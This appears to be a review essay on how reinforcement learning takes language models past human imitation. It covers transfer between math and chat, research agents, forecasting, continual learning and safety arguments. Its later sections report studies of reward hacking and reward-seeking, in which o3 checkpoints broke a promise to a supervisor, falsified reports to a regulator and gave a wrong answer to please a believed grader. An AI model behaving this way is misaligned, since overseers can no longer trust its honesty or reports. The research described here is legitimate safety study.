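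Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did test open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
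| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, with matching rewards | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model. Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, but much less than training on chat did. Using 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, didn't close the gap, and the resulting model reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Longer or more heavily formatted responses don't explain the gap, since the chat-trained model still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for both.

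Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than the reverse. The model trained on chat nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on MATH500, even though its training used no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning from people's preferences.

Another language model judged the responses in both conversation tests, and neither test compared those responses with what skilled people would write. The results show that some of the benefit of training on checkable tasks carries over to other work, but they can't show whether that training takes a model past human level in that work.

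### Research work inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks from its staff without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated completion rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the models' abilities may not account for the whole increase, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

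The success rate also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A lack of automatic checks doesn't explain this gap, because developers can test much of that code automatically, and some work is hard even when it can be checked.

Choosing what to research is much harder to check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. These are impressions from interviews, but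 they suggest that people's lead in research judgement is shrinking.

### Forecasts and slow feedback

Forecasting doesn't need a human judge because events eventually show who was right. The check is slow, though, and a single result says little about how good a forecast was. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The usual logarithmic score rewards each with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The better forecaster's average lead is

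$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.022$$

but the lead on any one question is either +0.15 or −0.29. It takes about 350 questions like this before the average lead is twice its standard error. A developer can train a model on past questions whose outcomes it hasn't seen, but the supply of new questions grows only as fast as events happen.

Still, AI forecasters have caught up quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

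de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close. The best bots have therefore reached roughly the level of skilled professionals, but this comparison doesn't show them clearly above it, as the 2026 contests did in programming.

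### Learning on the job

Some work takes years and changes the person who does it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because their weights stay fixed after training.

In March 2026, Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information, which notes can help with, from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the years of learning in between.

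Byrnes's main example resembles the earlier one about predicting AlphaZero's progress, but uses a program that learns to play an Atari game. A transformer trained to predict the program's moves has fixed weights when it is used. To keep discovering better strategies, it would have to reproduce, with its weights fixed, what the program achieved by changing its own weights over millions of steps. A predictor with unlimited computation could work out the learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks this is impractical for a real transformer. He thinks the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them, and that running them is no longer imitation.

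In the comments on the post, Byrnes extends the claim to RLVR. Reinforcement changes a model's weights during training, but they are fixed once training ends, just as they are after imitation. On this view, neither imitation nor reinforcement can teach a model to keep learning after training. He doesn't conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

Several readers replied that a model can learn within a long context, meaning the text it can read while it works. It can write notes and use them later, and reinforcement on longer tasks would reward it for taking useful ones. In response, Byrnes imagined a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read in its context. He predicts that it couldn't build on them. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and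 the model has only a limited number of layers in which to work through such a chain each time it produces a token. The same limit would apply to the model's own notes, since they would also be text in its context.

One reader objected that good notes could shorten the chain. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to itself, and its early layers can use that explanation when it moves on to the next idea. Written steps get around the layer limit this way in the card-swapping task. But a row of cards fits in a few tokens. It's unclear whether a model could write down its understanding of a new field in a form it could use as easily, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

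The small experiments that readers cited don't settle the matter. One reader pointed to an imitator that seemed to outperform the reinforcement learner it had copied, but later agreed that the graph didn't show this, because the imitator had probably seen the learner at a later, better stage. As a fairer test, Byrnes suggested ending the training record before the learner reaches its best and checking whether the imitator continues to improve. Another reader trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of a rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, and the network reportedly kept learning until step 100. That rule only requires keeping a few running totals, which is far simpler than learning a new field.

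Readers also questioned whether AI research needs this much new learning. One argued that the field already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find. Another pointed out that Byrnes's reasoning might once have ruled out eight-hour programming tasks, since a programmer has to learn an unfamiliar code base along the way. Byrnes replied that someone who had already read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. If so, success on long tasks is weak evidence against his claim, and testing it would require tasks that depend on concepts missing from the training data.

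Developers could also let a model keep changing its weights, such as by training it repeatedly on its own best work. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, but he doubts that language models could use it to develop useful new concepts without outside help. People made progress in mathematics for centuries without automatic proof checkers. When a reader cited a recent system that improved at mathematics in a similar way, Byrnes noted that it relied on such a checker, Lean, to decide which proofs were valid.

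## Whether safety arguments about imitation survive reinforcement learning

Much of the interest in imitation comes from AI safety. Some researchers hoped that a system that copied people would be no more capable than people, or would at least behave like them. Others thought imitation offered no such protection. Most of these arguments concern systems that only imitate, but the leading models are now also trained with reinforcement learning.

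### Whether imitation limits what a system can do

According to one safety argument, an imitator can do only about as much as the people it copies, and nobody with ordinary human abilities could cause a catastrophe that the rest of humanity couldn't stop, so an imitator couldn't either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accepts the premise about ability, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that such a limit has a safety benefit.

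The premise that imitators can't exceed people is only roughly true, even for systems trained purely by imitation. The chess models that learned from weak players beat the best of those players, and the models that learned from artificial authors could combine facts even when no single author knew all of them. Those gains were modest, so a weaker premise, that imitators can't far exceed people, may still hold. But a thousand copies of a system with a competent hacker's skill, running without rest, could do harm that one hacker couldn't. A limit on pure imitators also no longer applies to the leading systems, which combine imitation with reinforcement learning and search and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

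Imitation does offer a more precise guarantee. Suppose people would give a certain harmful response with probability $p$, and a model copies them accurately. A single response from the model is then harmful with probability $p$. If a program draws $N$ responses and picks one by any rule,

$$\Pr(\text{the program picks a harmful response}) \le Np$$

because the program can't pick a harmful response unless the model has written one. If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 100, the limit is one in 10,000.

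Reinforcement learning has no useful limit of this kind. With a penalty as loose as R1-Zero's, reward can in theory make even an extremely rare response nearly certain. Even for imitation, the guarantee holds only if the model has learned the right probability for very rare responses, which a low average loss doesn't ensure.

### Whether reinforcement makes the dispute about prediction moot

Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, implies that imitating humans would not make a system safe. He argues that predicting human text well can require abilities its writers lacked, and that training keeps rewarding such abilities past the human level. A system could therefore think in superhuman ways while its output looked human.

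The evidence supports the premises better than any claim of danger. Small models beat people at guessing the next token, but that doesn't make them dangerous. A 2024 reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought the question had lost its practical importance because developers no longer relied on human text alone. If reinforcement learning takes systems past human experts anyway, it may not matter whether prediction could have done so.

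How far reinforcement learning can take a model trained to imitate text depends on what the model already computes. To predict a struggling student's wrong answer, the model may first work out the right one. Imitation trains it to write the student's answer. If it has worked out both, a reward for correct answers only has to change which one it writes, which is much easier than teaching it the subject.

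The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some evidence that the starting point matters. It borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become during reinforcement learning. If $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, and its average reward is $g$ standard deviations above that of the alternatives, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. A behaviour that starts at 10% has to gain 2.2 in log-odds to reach half of all responses, while one that starts at 0.1% has to gain 6.9. With the same constant advantage, the rarer behaviour takes about three times as long.

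The developers fitted the constant on one run. They then used a matching equation for the reward to predict the gains in each of its parts across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Using only measurements from before reinforcement began, they also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a similar point with a model in which behaviours with an early lead tend to extend it.

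The Beam model had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its results don't isolate the effect of text prediction. Its reward also levelled off at the starting model's pass@k score, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models learned to solve longer chains of functions that their starting model almost never solved. The starting model therefore strongly affects the outcome of reinforcement learning but doesn't fully determine it. The dispute about prediction still matters for forecasting, because a better predictor may have abilities nobody has seen it use, which a short period of reinforcement learning could bring out.

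### Whether imitation keeps behaviour human

A different argument is that a model which learned most of its behaviour from people should share their ordinary restraint, along with their faults. People rarely pursue one goal with complete disregard for everything else. If reinforcement learning changes the learned behaviour only a little, the finished model will still act and reason roughly as people do.

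Byrnes holds a qualified version of this view. He thinks reinforcement learning on its own produces ruthless systems, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. He also thinks today's models are mostly decent because most of their abilities come from imitation, and occasionally ruthless because the rest come from RLVR. He expects more RLVR to make them less decent, but doesn't know how quickly.

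There is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the behaviour he worries about. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward or a flawed measure of success. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Exploiting a flaw in this way is called reward hacking. It differs from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that spun a boat in circles, which was reward hacking even though the program had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward while doing what its developers want, as when it could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it.

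### Siding with the grader

A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that follows its developers' intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy read that the grader rewarded a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models responded to them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If $R$ is how often a copy writes code in style $f$, the measure is

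$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model's answers follow the grader's preference over users'. The contrast between the two preferences matters because a model with information about only the grader's preference might answer as if users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the models were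 not simply becoming more responsive to everyone.

The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the models broke their promise:

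| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 67. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

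The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did at 87%. Its behavior changed more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It then mostly kept its promise, even though its documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would earn reward.

The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests but smaller and less certain on the other two, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often in those tests. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents better, but the researchers checked this and other explanations, and none accounted for the trend. The method is imperfect, since it found a slight preference for the grader on three of four tests even in a model trained to please users. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model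 would behave.

The effect also varies between models. Reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests raised its average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. Similar training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15 points. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. The amount and kind of reinforcement may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

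None of these experiments compared models with people, who also behave differently depending on what their employer rewards, so the experiments don't show that reinforcement took the models' conduct outside the human range. But they are evidence against relying on imitation to keep a model's conduct stable, because continued reinforcement in the o3 run made honesty depend much more on the grader.

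### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking what a grader wants works in many environments. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

The log-odds from the Beam equation illustrate why. Suppose reward-seeking starts at −10, the ordinary skill needed in each environment starts at −2, and a whole training run adds 12 to any strategy that earns reward throughout. With one environment, reward-seeking ends at 2 and the ordinary skill at 10, so the ordinary skill is much more common. If the developer spreads the same training over 12 environments, each ordinary skill gains only 1 and ends at −1. If what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others, reward-seeking still gains 12 and ends at 2, above each ordinary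 skill.

Variety in training environments can also favour strategies other than reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalises widely too. Careful reading and honest checking are also useful in many environments. Variety favours reward-seeking over these strategies only if reward-seeking earns more reward or spreads more easily.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a way to test arguments about which traits spread during training. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper's tests on several training pipelines and models support the framework as a description of training, but they don't show that variety caused the trend in the o3 run.

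The outcome also depends on how developers train. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers motivations that help a model do well in training, including reward-seeking, and calls it "far from certain" that they will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits behaviour the developer would normally forbid. If the model exploits a loophole with permission, reinforcement is less likely to teach it to disobey.

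### Penalizing departures from human behaviour

Developers could try to preserve human-like conduct by penalizing the model for diverging from an imitator, as the KL term in GRPO does. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) argues that this may fail with a sufficiently capable system. The penalty measures the distance from a prediction of what people would do, and even a good predictor's predictions are uncertain in an unfamiliar situation.

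Their analysis uses an idealised predictor $\xi$ that averages many hypotheses $\nu_i$ about how a person behaves, each with a weight $w_i$. Since $\xi$ gives every course of action at least $w_i$ times the probability that $\nu_i$ gives it, a system that acts exactly as $\nu_i$ describes incurs a total divergence of at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu_i \,\|\, \xi) \le \log\frac{1}{w_i}$$

This limit holds however long the system runs. Suppose that, after something unprecedented happens, the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a person adopting some simple plan from then on. If the plan earns a high reward, the system can follow it with a total divergence from the predictor of at most 13.8 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, that is an average of at most about 0.0014 nats per token.

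The penalty measures distance from the predictor, not from a real person, so it can be small even for a plan that a real person might never adopt. In familiar situations, the predictor has seen what people do, so it gives very little weight to bad hypotheses about their behaviour, and the penalty for following one is large. In new situations it lacks this evidence, and an idealised predictor of this kind gives simple plans relatively high weight, which lowers the penalty for following them. A capable system might even create an unusual situation to escape the penalty.

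The argument assumes near-ideal prediction and a very capable system. Cohen and his co-authors also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they say current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it and asks a person for help with whatever probability is left over. If the true description of the person, $\mu$, is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. For any policy $\pi$,

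$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi_{\min}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

so a small penalty guarantees that the system stays close to the person. This is a theoretical proposal, and a system that asked for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagreed could need a great deal of it.

Developers of reasoning models have mostly moved away from keeping the trained model close to its base model. The KL penalty in R1-Zero's training, for example, did little to keep the finished model close.

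### Whether readable reasoning is still human reasoning

A model's chains of thought seem to show directly how far reinforcement has moved it from human patterns. Byrnes points out that they could in principle look like random tokens from many languages. An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the reasoning, so he would expect heavy reinforcement to make it steadily harder to read. The chains of leading models are odd in places but still largely readable, so he infers that reinforcement has changed the models much less than imitation has.

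This inference is weaker if developers work to keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. Language may also remain useful to the model as a compact way to store ideas that its layers learned to process in pretraining.

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that reasoning can stay readable while words shift in meaning, important steps disappear or the text stops determining the answer. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that reinforcement learning can't have totally transformed a model whose reasoning people can still follow. Smaller changes that matter to safety are compatible with that claim.

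In their April 2026 experiments, Yu and colleagues found that on 19 of 40 kinds of problem, a model's answers depended less on its written reasoning after RLVR than before.

They also tested whether the reasoning contained enough information to reach an answer. They removed the answer from the chain and asked another model to guess it, once with the original question and once without. If the two guesses matched, the chain counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

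Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, probably because the model could solve many of the other tasks without written reasoning. Harder problems, such as a long list of card swaps, may be different, because the model has to write down intermediate results in some form. These experiments used small models and puzzles, so they don't show how often a leading system's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning.

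Imitation could repair some of the damage. When Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a small set of good reasoning examples, both measures rose sharply and kept improving during RLVR. Rewarding the two measures directly also improved them, without reducing accuracy. Developers can therefore partly choose how readable and useful a model's reasoning is.

Larger models can also think about grading without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues report that an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Reading chains of thought would miss those cases, but the chains are still valuable evidence when models do write about their graders. In one example from the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking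 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

### Whether a thin layer can decide a system's goals

In Byrnes's picture, reinforcement learning adds a thin layer of goal pursuit to a huge body of human knowledge and habit. This fits some analyses cited in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning changes only a small subset of a model's parameters.

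But a small change can determine how a system uses the rest of its knowledge. A chess program scores positions and chooses moves that lead to high scores. Reversing the sign of the score changes almost nothing in the code and leaves the program's knowledge of chess intact, but makes it play to lose.

The reader who had contrasted facts about pastries with compact methods of reasoning argued that goals and dispositions may also take up very little information, so the share of a model's information that came from pretraining is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. The reader saw no reasonable bound on how quickly reinforcement could dilute a model's niceness. Pretraining text also contains ruthless characters and deliberately strange aliens, so reinforcement could combine patterns that people wrote into something quite inhuman.

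Byrnes largely accepted this but replied that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Once a developer connects the model to tools, its prediction of what a person would do next can become an action towards a goal that comes from human behaviour. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to bound the rate of dilution from first principles, but pointed out that there is now some evidence from real models.

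On that evidence, the amount of reinforcement learning is a poor guide to its effect. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests made it side with the grader far more often, even on questions of coding style, where there was nothing to cheat at. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no detectable effect of this kind. Byrnes also concludes from his own view that if a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes obvious problems, the much larger amounts companies plan could cause worse ones.

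### Whether developers could rely on imitation alone

If reinforcement learning is the source of the danger, developers might avoid it. The argument for doing so assumes that an imitator of decent people would be safe and could be capable enough to be useful. The researchers who want systems to imitate people over months of work hold something like this view, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* explores a related strategy.

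Imitation alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which he says was trained without reinforcement learning. He considers Sydney badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way and without the relentless pursuit of a goal that he associates with reinforcement learning. Human-like misbehaviour may be easier to anticipate, but it could still be dangerous in a much more capable system.

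Imitation can also teach a model to seek reward. To validate their method, Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please its grader. On short programming tasks, that copy favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. An imitator's behavior depends on its examples, which now often come from reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass on a teacher's habits along with its skills, and ordinary web text now includes much that such models wrote.

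For the original safety argument to apply, a developer would have to train on text from people and avoid selecting the model's best attempts for further training, since that selection acts as a reward. The more strictly the developer followed these rules, the more capability the system would probably lose, particularly on long tasks.

Avoiding reinforcement learning could also make models less safe in some ways. RLVR made Nemotron 3 Ultra much better at not guessing on questions it couldn't answer. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model more or less honest depends on what the developer rewards, and on whether the model learns to be honest in general or only when it expects a grader to check.
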